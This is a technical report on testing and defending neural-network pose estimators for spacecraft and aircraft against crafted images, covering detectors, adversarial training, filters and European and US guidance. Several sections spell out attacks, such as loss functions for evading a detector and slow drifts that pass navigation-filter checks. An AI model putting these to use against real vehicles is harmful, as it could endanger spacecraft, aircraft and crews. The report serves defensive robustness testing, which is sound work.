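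Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, tested mainly with AutoAttack. The newest entries date from 2024, so later networks may do better.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
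| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps | ResNet-50, best entry | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps | Best entry of any design | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-50 rows, where the training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points. The best ImageNet entry has higher accuracy, but it is a large vision transformer, a different design, so its score does not show that its training caused no loss.

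Defences have improved, but slowly. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scored 44.04% on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the best score in late 2020 was 65.87%. Several of the leading entries since then have trained on extra images from generative models. Spacecraft engineers can render as many labelled images as they like, which might help them in a similar way.

Three robust networks from the leaderboard show the same weakness in fog that Ford and colleagues found. In the heaviest fog of the corruption benchmark, Croce and colleagues measured accuracies of 22.0% to 38.8% for the three networks, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network.

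The budget also has to suit the lighting. Suppose a shaded solar panel is only 10 brightness steps brighter than the space behind it. With a budget of 8, an attacker can erase the edge by darkening the panel by 5 steps and brightening the background by 5, and no training can make a network detect an edge that is no longer in the image.

An informed attacker would look for changes the training did not cover, such as a sticker on the target.

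### Federated training for runway detection

A team at Lancaster University applied adversarial training to landing images in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*. In federated learning, several organisations train copies of a network on their own images and send only the changes in its weights to a central server, so the images stay private. Federated learning alone does not protect the network from crafted inputs, and a dishonest participant could send a harmful update.

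The team started with a vision transformer of 307 million parameters, trained on road images because lane markings resemble runways. Five simulated participants each had 2,800 images from LARD. Training kept the original weights fixed and adjusted only about 7.4 million numbers that scale and shift the network's internal features. Each clean image came with an attacked copy, and the training loss penalised differences between their features.

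The team reported the average error across six pose numbers as a percentage, without explaining what 100% represents. The error was 19.5% on clean synthetic images and 26.3% on clean real ones. The table gives the errors on attacked images.

| Training method | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| With attacked copies | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Federated, without attacked copies | 44.2% | 50.7% |
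| Federated, with attacked copies | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| Same, training only the scale-and-shift numbers | 21.4% | 29.0% |

Training on attacked copies made the largest difference, and training only 7.4 million parameters did not worsen the results. In the final version, attacks raised the error by only about 2 to 3 points above its level on clean inputs.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team generated the training and test images with the same seven attack methods. The network may have learned to handle the patterns those methods produce, and an attack with a different loss or more steps could still defeat it. The paper also does not state a perturbation budget, so readers cannot tell how large a change the network withstood.

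### Detecting attacked frames

A detector tries to recognise attacked images without changing the pose network. The detector Wang and colleagues built for the City and ESA project uses SHAP values, which measure how much each input to a calculation contributed to the result. They are based on Shapley values from game theory.

Calculating SHAP values for every pixel would have meant more than a million values per output. Wang and colleagues instead used the 1,000 numbers to which their pose network reduces each image. The detector processes a frame as follows:

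1. The pose network calculates the 1,000 numbers and uses them to produce nine outputs, three for position and six for attitude.
2. A method called DeepSHAP calculates how much each of the 1,000 numbers contributed to each output, compared with the average over 1,000 training images. This gives a table of 9 × 1,000 values.
3. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences, reads the table one row at a time.
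4. Four more layers reduce the result to a single number, which labels the frame as attacked or clean.

The detector's LSTM processes the nine outputs for a single frame as a sequence. LSTMs usually process data over time, but this one does not compare a frame with earlier ones.

The SHAP values are probably much simpler than their name suggests. The output layers come directly after the 1,000 numbers, and output layers that predict continuous values are normally linear. If these are, the contribution of number j to output k is

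φₖⱼ = wₖⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where zⱼ is the number for this frame, z̄ⱼ its average over the comparison images and wₖⱼ the weight connecting it to the output. With a weight of 0.5 m, a value of 2.0 and an average of 1.4, the contribution is 0.3 m. The table would then hold no information beyond the 1,000 numbers themselves, and an attacker could easily calculate gradients through it.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on SHAP values from 15,000 clean images and 15,000 FGSM images, with the FGSM images split equally among budgets of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They then tested it on three simulated approaches with attacks in bursts of five frames, and on the laboratory photographs with attacks in bursts of ten. They report average accuracies of 99.21% on the simulated approaches and 96.29% on the photographs. These figures match the averages over only the three smallest budgets. Over all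 five, the averages are 99.5% and 97.8%.

The same project tested an LSTM and a transformer as detectors for its simulated Mars lander. ESA gives these accuracies:

| Test | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test samples | 97.16% | 96.58% |
| Attack continues until touchdown | 96.06% | 97.89% |
| Attack lasts 30 time steps | 90.16% | 92.92% |

The last test was harder because the attack pushed the lander into situations not covered in its training. The detectors then had to distinguish attacked images from clean but unfamiliar ones. A spacecraft detector could have the same difficulty whenever the lighting or the target's attitude is unusual.

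ESA has also funded research on detecting adversarial examples for other uses of neural networks in space, such as rover guidance and star tracking. ESA's *Robust machine learning systems for dependable space applications* describes a project to detect and reject these inputs on representative space hardware. The project reached technology readiness level 5 on a nine-level scale, but ESA's public summary gives no detection rates.

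### False alarms over a whole approach

Wang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of all frames labelled correctly, which combines missed attacks with false alarms. They do not report a false-alarm rate, which an operator would need before letting a detector interrupt an approach.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, an approach of 2,500 clean frames would produce about 25 false alarms. If the errors were independent, only about 1 approach in 80 billion would have none. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in an approach to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 250,000 frames. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would need about 750,000 independent clean frames without a false alarm.

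Attacks are also likely to be rare. Suppose one approach in a thousand contains a 20-frame attack and the detector flags all 20 frames. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, a thousand approaches would produce 20 correct alarms and about 25,000 false ones.

The published results suggest a false-alarm rate well below 1% on the test images. The detector made no mistakes in the simulated approaches at a budget of 0.5, and the budget does not affect clean frames. If attacks began at random on one clean frame in five, as the description suggests, roughly half of the 7,500 frames were clean. If the frames were independent, no false alarms in 3,000 or more clean frames would put the rate below about 0.1%. However, neighbouring frames from the same renderer are far from independent, and even a 0.1% rate would mean two or three false alarms per approach.

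Most of the errors at a budget of 0.01 were therefore probably missed attacks. In the laboratory test, the detector mislabelled 9.56% of all frames at that budget. About two-thirds of the frames were under attack, so if all the errors were missed attacks, the detector missed roughly one attacked frame in seven.

Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most isolated false alarms. But unusual glare can last for many frames and cause several false alarms in a row, and an attacker could avoid three consecutive alarms by leaving every third frame unaltered.

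### Input filters and gradient masking

An input filter slightly alters every image before the network receives it, to try to remove any crafted pattern. Blurring, JPEG compression and rounding each pixel to a coarser brightness scale can all serve as filters. Filtering takes little computation, but it removes detail the network needs to measure a distant target accurately.

Filters can also make a network look more robust than it is. Suppose software rounds each pixel of the four-pixel camera to the nearest 0.05 before estimating the range. For the image (0.62, 0.20, 0.50, 0.32), the estimator receives (0.60, 0.20, 0.50, 0.30) and gives the correct range of 10.0 m. A very small change to any pixel disappears after rounding, so every slope is zero. FGSM then gives no direction in which to change the pixels, and a tester might conclude that the filter works.

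An attacker can ignore the filter when calculating the slopes, which are then 12, −8, 6 and −14, as before. A step of 0.01 gives pixel values of (0.63, 0.19, 0.51, 0.31). The filter rounds the first pixel up to 0.65 and restores the other three, so the estimate rises to 10.6 m. Without the filter, the same attack would have produced an estimate of 10.36 m, so the filter made the worst error larger even though it hid the gradient.

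Some defences seem to work only because they hide the gradient that many attacks rely on, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found it in seven of nine defences presented at a single conference. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They mainly did this in two ways. When a step blocked the gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate it, and when a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many runs. Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but its guarantee is proved mathematically and does not depend on hiding the gradient.

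Croce and colleagues exclude several kinds of defence from the RobustBench leaderboard because they often only make gradient attacks harder. To be listed, a network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. Even so, the leaderboard's late-2020 table includes four published defences that classified 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but no more than 1.35% under attack.

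A filter can also serve as a detector. *Feature Squeezing* compares the network's output with and without filtering and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. For pose estimation, the alarm threshold could be a fraction of the pose tolerance. An attacker who knows about the detector would look for an image change that moves both estimates to the same wrong pose.

### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence when computing the misleading input. The attacks in the City and ESA tests were not adaptive. Wang and colleagues used FGSM to raise the pose network's loss, with no term for evading the detector, and tested the detector at the same perturbation budgets they had used to train it. The high accuracies therefore show only that the detector recognises FGSM patterns, not attacks in general.

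One adaptive attack would maximise

E/τ − λD(x + δ),

where E is the pose error, τ the tolerance, D the detector's output, close to 1 for an attacked frame, and λ a constant that controls the balance between the two aims. The attacker would run PGD on this quantity and adjust λ until the altered image passed the detector and still exceeded the pose tolerance.

The structure of the City detector suggests another attack. The attacker takes a clean image x′ of the target in the wrong pose and searches for the change that minimises

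‖z(x + δ) − z(x′)‖²  subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where z is the list of 1,000 numbers. If the two lists matched exactly, the pose network would output the wrong pose, and the SHAP values would be those of a clean image. The detector would have nothing left to recognise. An experiment would have to establish how closely the lists can match within a small budget, but it would test the detector far more severely than FGSM.

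Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, are likely to succeed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detection methods by choosing new loss functions. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack may fail because it is poorly designed, so people who did not design the defence should also attack it.

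A realistic attacker might not know that a detector exists or might not have its weights. The detector could stop such an attacker even if an adaptive attack would defeat it. But engineers usually cannot be sure what an attacker knows, and secrecy is hard to restore once a design leaks. They should therefore report results for informed and uninformed attackers separately.

### What the navigation filter can catch

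The navigation filter already predicts where the target should be, so it can reject estimates that are too far from its prediction. For range, a common rule is to reject the measured value z if

|z − ẑ| > 3√(P + R),

where ẑ is the predicted range, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 m and the measurement 0.10 m, the limit is about 0.34 m. A sudden error of 3 m would fail this check, which the simulated chaser in the City and ESA project lacked.

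A patient attacker can avoid sudden jumps by increasing the error gradually. When the filter accepts a measurement, it closes a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the gap between its prediction and the measurement, and here K is 0.2. If the attacker increases the error by r metres per frame, the average gap settles at r/K, which is only 10 cm when r = 2 cm. After 100 frames, the camera's range estimate is wrong by 2 m and the filter's by about 1.9 m, although random noise would make the filter reject only about 2% of the frames.

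Averaging the gaps over several frames catches this drift. Over 25 frames, random errors in the average have a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm, so an average gap of 10 cm would stand out. The attacker can respond by slowing the drift to 0.5 cm per frame. The average gap is then 2.5 cm, which could easily be chance, and the filter's error still passes 0.3 m after about 64 frames.

Many navigation filters also estimate velocity, which makes a steady drift harder to notice. The filter can treat the drift as real motion between the spacecraft, and the gap between its predictions and the measurements then shrinks towards zero. Comparing the estimated motion with the thruster commands and accelerometer readings may expose the false velocity, but only if it is larger than the errors in those measurements.

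Rejecting frames also makes the prediction less certain, because no new measurements correct it. If the relative velocity is uncertain by 1 cm/s, 60 seconds without a measurement adds 0.6 m to the uncertainty in range and widens the acceptance limit to about 1.8 m. An attacker who keeps sending bad estimates may therefore eventually get one accepted.

An attacker needs precise control over the error in every frame to produce a slow drift, which is much harder than causing a large error of any kind. FGSM does not give that control, so a test of the filter should use a targeted attack that chooses a slightly worse pose for each frame.

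### A second sensor

A second sensor can reveal a slow drift because its errors do not follow the camera's. If a laser rangefinder has a standard deviation of 0.05 m and the camera 0.10 m, their estimates should rarely differ by more than 0.34 m. An alarm set at that difference would detect the drift at about that size, however slowly it grew. A simple rangefinder cannot check attitude. A scanning lidar can, but it is heavy and uses a lot of power.

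A second camera with the same kind of network is a weaker check, because a printed pattern is visible to both cameras and attacks often transfer between networks. A thermal camera may be more useful, since a pattern printed in visible colours might not appear in the infrared. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier network, ChiNet, that takes a thermal image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Combining the images this way can improve accuracy, but it produces only one pose estimate, whereas two separate estimates would allow the chaser to compare them.

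An informed attacker might blind the second sensor, the rangefinder. If the chaser then relies on the camera alone, the rangefinder adds little protection. Losing the rangefinder close to the target should be a reason to stop.

### Fallback manoeuvres

An alarm is useful only if the spacecraft can respond safely. ESA acknowledges that its project did not thoroughly examine what should happen after a detection, and Wang and colleagues leave correcting an attacked pose estimate to future work.

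The simplest response is to ignore the frame and continue on the predicted path. This may be enough for a short attack, but it becomes less safe as the prediction loses accuracy. If the alarms continue, the chaser can stop and hold its distance, or retreat along a path it planned before the attack. It should not use the suspect camera estimates to steer the retreat.

An alarm must come while the spacecraft still has room to stop. A chaser that closes at 5 cm/s and can slow down by 1 mm/s each second needs 50 seconds and 1.25 m to stop. If its range estimate has slowly drifted 1.9 m too high, the chaser will be only 1.1 m away when the estimate is 3 m, and an alarm at that moment will be too late for it to stop in time.

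Mission planners can reduce the danger by choosing approach paths that miss the target if the thrusters stop. This is difficult in the last few metres before docking, when the chaser must head straight for the target, so the alarm threshold may need to be lower there.

Every retreat uses propellant and time, so a false alarm wastes both. A fallback also makes an attack easier for someone who only wants to prevent an inspection, because a crude pattern can set off the detector without having to produce any particular pose. A closed-loop test should therefore count abandoned approaches as well as collisions.

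### Surfaces designed for recognition

When the same organisation controls the target and the chaser, it can make the target easier to recognise. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used the methods behind adversarial patches but reversed the aim, choosing the pattern that minimises the network's loss while leaving its weights unchanged. For three-dimensional objects, they rendered the pattern in random positions and against random backgrounds, much like expectation over transformation (EOT).

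A patch covering 5% of a photograph raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the researchers designed it without using any of those corruptions. They also taped printed patches to four household objects and photographed the objects from various angles. Accuracy rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, and by 16 to 22 percentage points for the other three objects.

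Salman and colleagues also designed a landing pad for a simulated drone. The landing task is closer to pose estimation because the network estimated the drone's sideways position relative to the pad from an aerial image, although it did not have to estimate attitude or a full three-dimensional position. With the optimised pad, the drone landed correctly more often and took less time, including in simulated bad weather.

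Ordinary visual markers can also help a camera find its position, but their accuracy often falls at steep viewing angles, and they need software that recognises them. An optimised surface works with an existing network. For a satellite like Tango, an asymmetrical pattern might also prevent the mirror-image errors that Church and Nikolian found in their keypoint network.

The main limitation of this defence is that nobody can repaint a dead satellite before the first visit, so it suits new satellites that will need servicing later. The owner would have to choose a pattern that also works for networks developed after launch and survives years of sunlight and radiation. Black shadow would hide the pattern, just as it hides an attacker's marking.

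Salman and colleagues tested their designs against corruption and bad weather, but not against an attacker. A network that relies heavily on a helpful pattern may fail badly if someone covers the pattern or places a copy of it elsewhere. Testers should try both attacks and also compute new adversarial patches with the helpful pattern in place.

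## What space and aviation guidance asks for

European guidance for both spacecraft and aircraft now includes tests with deliberately misleading inputs, but engineers must still make the hardest choices, such as which attacks to run, how large a change to allow and how much error counts as failure. Most of the guidance is advice that companies may ignore unless it is made binding. A space agency can make a test binding by writing it into a project's requirements, and an aviation regulator can do so by making it a condition of certifying a particular aircraft.

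### The European space handbook

The main text for spacecraft is the *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) from ECSS, the body through which ESA, national space agencies and industry associations develop common standards. The handbook acknowledges that ECSS's existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control software, not systems that learn. ESA and other agencies have not finalised a standard for AI, so each project has to define its own. In the meantime, ECSS advises engineers to apply the ordinary software standards as far as they can.

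The handbook covers software in criticality categories B, C and D, but not A, the highest. Software is in category A if its failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone or destroying a crewed spacecraft, and nothing else in the system compensates. If hardware, other software or an operational procedure does compensate, the software moves down to category B.

The handbook covers a pose network that guides a chaser to a crewed station only if something else can prevent a collision when the pose is wrong. If that safeguard is software, it also belongs in category A. The handbook would therefore not cover a neural network that detects attacks if that network were the safeguard, but a simple hardware rangefinder cut-off could still be used.

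For an uncrewed target, the category is less clear. ECSS rates loss of the mission and major damage to another flight system as critical, one step below catastrophic. That would put the network in category B, or in C with a suitable safeguard. However, ECSS also lists "loss of system" as catastrophic, so the mission's own safety analysis would have to determine the category.

### The handbook's tests

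ECSS defines local robustness as the extent to which a system gives equivalent responses to similar inputs, and global robustness as its ability to do the intended job when inputs are abnormal or unknown. The definition of local robustness does not limit how much "similar" images may differ. It also compares outputs only with each other, so a system whose range estimates were always 2 m too long would count as locally robust. Setting limits on perturbation size and pose error would fix both problems.

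The testing chapter treats the following methods separately, along with others such as measuring how many of a network's units the test images activate.

| Method | What the engineers vary |
|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | Random noise in the images |
| Out-of-distribution tests | The kind of image, so that it differs from the training images |
| Adversarial tests | The image, in a way meant to cause a mistake |
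| Formal methods | Nothing, because a proof covers a whole set of inputs |
| Statistical tests | Conditions drawn at random from a model of the mission |
| Bit flips | The network's stored weights |

ECSS lists noise augmentation among the tests but describes it as adding noise to the training data. This may help a network tolerate noise, but engineers can check whether it worked only by also adding noise to images they kept out of training. ECSS sensibly recommends modelling the noise expected in operation, including the effects of an ageing sensor.

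In adversarial testing, engineers feed the network adversarial examples and check its outputs. The ECSS handbook sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows, and by whether the attacker tampers with the training data, alters the input or copies the model. It says adversarial testing "can be considered per application", taking into account how feasible each attack is, and leaves the details of attacks and defences out of scope. A project could therefore follow the handbook without running any attacks, or by running only one-step FGSM.

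ECSS lists adversarial training and detectors as possible defences. It also lists gradient masking, which researchers treat as a flaw because it hides failures without removing them, and defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had defeated years earlier.

ECSS warns that formal proofs become difficult as soon as a network is non-trivial, and recommends backing them up with sampling. It describes three kinds of proof. The first bounds every output the network can produce from a set of inputs, the second shows that a disturbance does not change a classifier's decision, and the third covers a whole control loop that contains a neural network. For a chaser, the third kind would mean proving that the spacecraft stays in its approach corridor, which is closer to what the mission needs than a proof about one image.

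### Rare failures and flipped bits

One of the statistical methods in the handbook, subset simulation, can find failures that ordinary noise tests miss. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(E > e₁) · P(E > e₂, given E > e₁) · … · P(E > τ, given E > eₖ),

where E is the pose error, τ the tolerance and e₁ to eₖ are smaller errors on the way to it. A tester might start with 1,000 noisy copies of an image and keep the 100 with the largest errors. Small random changes to the noise in those 100 then produce a new set of 1,000, all with errors at least as large as the smallest of the 100. Each round reaches errors that are ten times rarer.

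The earlier range estimate failed in noise about once in 500 million trials. Subset simulation could find such a failure in about nine rounds, with fewer than 10,000 runs of the network and no gradients. The images in each round are related, so the estimated probability is less certain than it would be from the same number of independent runs. The failing images would also contain the full amount of noise, so finding a smaller harmful change would still take an attack.

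Bit-flip tests address a different problem, which is that radiation in space can change a single bit in memory. To test for this, the handbook suggests flipping bits in the network's weights. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage, because one flip can then change a weight by at most about half its range.

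ECSS calls these tests "Bit-Flip Attacks", a term from security research, where an attacker searches for the most damaging bits to flip. Radiation flips bits at random, so a test report should state whether the engineers simulated an attack or radiation, just as it should separate noise from crafted images.

Two other ECSS recommendations apply to crafted inputs. Engineers often shrink a trained network to fit a spacecraft's processor by removing some weights or storing them less precisely. ECSS recommends repeating the evaluation and tests on the shrunken version. It also recommends controlling access to a trained model as carefully as access to its training data, because someone could reverse-engineer what the model has learned. Protecting the weights also makes a white-box attack harder.

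### ESA's project to extend the handbook

ESA is funding a project that could fill in some of the missing detail. The space company KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space, and ESA's technical centre, ESTEC, are developing a plan and software for verifying and validating machine learning in space. They intend to try these out on Earth observation, vision-based navigation and detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry. The team hopes the work will help extend the ECSS handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard.

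The project includes vision-based navigation, the application closest to pose estimation. Its published aims do not mention crafted inputs, so the team may not attack the network. If it does, the results could give ECSS a basis for recommending particular attacks and budgets.

### EASA's objectives for aircraft

Aviation guidance is more detailed. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet each one. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work alongside them (Level 2). A network that helps a pilot find the runway would probably be Level 1.

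EASA distinguishes stability under expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions. It also distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

| Objective | Property | Version tested | Suggested test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | Stability | Trained model | Sensor noise, in normal and extreme conditions |
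| LM-13 | Robustness | Trained model | Extreme conditions such as fog, out-of-distribution cases, adversarial cases |
| IMP-09 | Stability | Inference model | Sensor noise, in normal and extreme conditions |
| IMP-10 | Robustness | Inference model | Extreme conditions such as fog, out-of-distribution cases |

The guidance mentions adversarial cases only for the trained model. Conversion can change the weights, so an attack on the trained model may not find the worst failure of the version that flies. Under another objective, IMP-06, the company should show that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties, which partly closes this gap. If the company lists adversarial robustness as one of those properties, it has to check robustness again after conversion, and getting the same results on an ordinary test set would not be enough.

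EASA also uses "adversarial" more loosely than researchers do. It applies the term to cases that do not come from the requirements but might affect the system's expected behaviour. An engineer could meet that description with a few unusual photographs, without computing any attacks.

However, EASA suggests a stronger approach, using exact optimisation tools to search for inputs that make the network fail, as an adversary would. The company could then add those inputs to the training data and retrain. This differs from the adversarial training described earlier, which computes new attacks throughout training. Retraining on a fixed collection may teach the network to handle only that collection, so testers would have to compute new attacks against the retrained network.

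Other tests cannot replace such a search, even if they cover the whole operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. EASA asks companies to evaluate performance across all pairs of the parameters that define this domain. For example, six parameters, such as distance, haze and sun angle, with five levels each give 375 pairs of settings, but 25 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. A crafted image can have the same distance, haze and sun angle as a clean one but differ in its pixels, which these parameters do not describe.

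### Safety or security

EASA treats crafted inputs as both a safety and a security matter. In its information security objectives, IS-01 to IS-03, it asks the company to identify threats specific to machine learning, document how it will reduce them and verify that the measures work. The threats include "evasion" attacks, which use crafted inputs, and "oracle" attacks, which query the network to learn about it. For verification against evasion, EASA refers back to the adversarial cases under LM-13, which are part of the ordinary assurance of the network.

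Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes more sharply between errors and faults, which it covers under robustness, and adversarial examples, which it covers under cybersecurity. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, which is linked to the Act and listed by iTeh Standards, is also classified under IT security.

The division between safety and security matters because the two fields assess risk differently. Safety engineers usually work with probabilities. A common target in aviation, which ECSS also cites, is less than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. If random noise would produce a particular image that causes a failure only once in a trillion frames, a safety analysis might reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who can alter the image could produce it deliberately, so security engineers ask who could make the change, what access they would need and what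 they could gain.

A project that leaves adversarial testing entirely to its security team may also fail to measure how much margin the network has. If the team decides that nobody can reach the camera data, it may see no reason to attack the network. EASA's cross-reference helps to prevent this, because LM-13 includes adversarial cases regardless of how likely an attack is.

Companies could also overlook physical attacks. The aircraft certification rules that EASA builds on concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. Painting a pattern beside a runway is not electronic interaction in the ordinary sense. EASA's description of evasion is broad enough to include the pattern, since it mentions only small changes to the input, but a company that started from the older definition might still leave it out.

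### What binds an aircraft maker in Europe

The concept paper is not law, but EASA can make parts of it binding through special conditions, which are requirements set for a particular product when existing rules do not cover it. EASA says it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

Two binding EU regulations, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, already require approved aviation organisations to manage information security risks, including those in their own processes for designing, producing and maintaining aircraft. This could help protect training data and model weights, but the regulations do not require organisations to test neural networks by attacking them.

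In November 2025, EASA also published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. The Act does not impose that part's requirements on aircraft directly, but Article 108 requires the EU to take them into account when it makes aviation rules.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025), which would connect the general specifications to existing aviation regulations (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal and did not mention the second. The paper places robustness testing under AI assurance, and it lists cyber threats among the things to monitor once a system is in use.

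In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the method behind the simulated Mars lander, and to Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. An autonomous chaser is similar to a Level 3 system, but EASA regulates aviation, so a spacecraft project would follow the guidance only by choice.

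### The joint industry standard

Manufacturers also want a common standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could accept. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is meant to cover the development and certification of AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

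The committee has published two preparatory documents, neither of which gives manufacturers a method for testing a network. The first, from 2021, sets out the committee's concerns about certifying AI. The second, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), defines terms and is explicitly not intended to provide guidance or safety objectives.

EUROCAE released a draft of the standard itself for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the final version in June 2026. They appear to have missed that date, because an annual report EUROCAE (2026) issued in June still listed ED-324 as under development. An earlier EUROCAE schedule had set a target of the end of 2026.

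Publication alone would not make the standard binding. Companies usually follow such standards because a regulator accepts them as a way of meeting its rules, and EASA and the FAA would each have to decide whether to accept this one.

### The FAA's roadmap

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024 and expects to revise it. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the roadmap contains no timetable. The roadmap describes an approach to regulation, so it does not give manufacturers test objectives as detailed as EASA's.

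Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that one of the FAA roadmap's seven principles is to use existing civil aviation processes where possible. The FAA expects developers to consider the full range of operating conditions a system will meet during its life, according to passages quoted by the news site Unmanned Airspace. If those conditions later change, the FAA would handle the problem through its existing programme for keeping conventional aircraft safe in service.

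Reports from flights work well for ordinary variation. They can reveal, for example, that a new kind of runway lighting confuses a network. Crafted inputs are harder to handle this way, because there may be no reports until somebody uses one.

Fixing a weakness also takes time. The FAA notes that developers can update a learned system only as often as they can show that each update is safe. EASA warns that an AI system's protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology, because no known defence works in every case. A researcher could publish a stronger attack long before a manufacturer had retrained the network, repeated its tests and gained approval for the new version. EASA therefore recommends designing these systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

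## What a robustness test for spaceborne pose estimation should cover

ECSS and EASA encourage adversarial testing, but neither sets out a complete test for a pose estimator. Engineers can build one from published methods, although many come from research on image classifiers and need adapting. The table lists the steps in order. "Inference" marks the parts that follow from the evidence on pose estimators but have no established procedure.

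| Step | Published practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix what counts as failure | Stating the attackers and operating conditions | A pose tolerance for each range |
| 2. Choose the images | Covering combinations of conditions | The split by range, attitude, sun angle and background |
| 3. Test each image clean, corrupted, with random noise and with crafted changes | All four tests, mostly on classifiers | Scoring them all against the pose tolerance |
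| 4. Attack the deployed software | Attacks on quantised classifiers | Budgets on the full camera frame |
| 5. Try patterns that could exist on a real target | Patches against object detectors | Markings and light on a spacecraft |
| 6. Let the estimates steer a simulated chaser | Closed-loop tests, with and without FGSM | Strong attacks over many frames, with realistic motion |
| 7. Repeat some tests with real cameras | Clean tests on benches and with robots | Replaying attacks there |
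| 8. Check the attacks and report the results | Checks and curves for classifiers | Results for each range band |

### Fixing the terms before the test

Engineers should base the pose tolerance on the mission, using the width of the approach corridor and the distance the chaser needs to stop. If they chose it after seeing the network's errors, they could let almost any network pass. *Development and Test of Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Pose Estimation* (Heydrich, Bonham-Carter and colleagues, 2025) gives targets for its network's average errors of 0.5 cm in position and 5° in attitude. The laboratory tests gave 0.61 cm and 2.34°, so readers can see that the network met the attitude target but missed the position target by about a fifth.

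An attack test also needs a limit for each image, not only for the average. A single score can combine the two errors:

s = max(E_T/τ_T, E_R/τ_R),

where E_T and E_R are the position and attitude errors and τ_T and τ_R the tolerances at that range. The image fails if s exceeds 1. With tolerances of 0.3 m and 5°, an estimate with errors of 0.12 m and 6° scores 1.2 and fails on attitude.

The operational design domain should list the ranges, tumbling rates, sun angles, backgrounds and exposure settings under which the network has to work. It should also state how far the target may differ from the computer model used in training, for example if it has lost a panel.

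For the attackers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend stating their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A spacecraft test could include these three:

- an attacker who has the network's weights and can alter the image data
- an attacker who can alter the image data but has only a similar network, or can only query the real one
- an attacker who can add a marking or light to the target but cannot reach the data.

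Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated in flight can meet both conditions, but a network's weights fail the first, because replacing them means retraining, retesting and uploading the network. The main test should therefore give the attacker the weights, even if the operator intends to keep them secret.

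### Choosing the images

Engineers can divide the distance to the target into bands and test the same number of images in each, because images sampled evenly in time from a planned approach would come mostly from its slowest part. For example, they could render 2,000 images, 500 in each of four bands. Five intervals of sun angle and two backgrounds, black space and the Earth, would then divide each band into ten groups of 50 images.

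If none of the 500 images in a band fails, the engineers can be 95% confident that the same attacks would succeed on fewer than 0.6% of images drawn in the same way. For a group of 50 with no failures, the limit rises to 5.8%, so the groups can reveal a weakness but are too small to rule one out. The calculation assumes independent images, so neighbouring frames from one approach should not count as separate tests.

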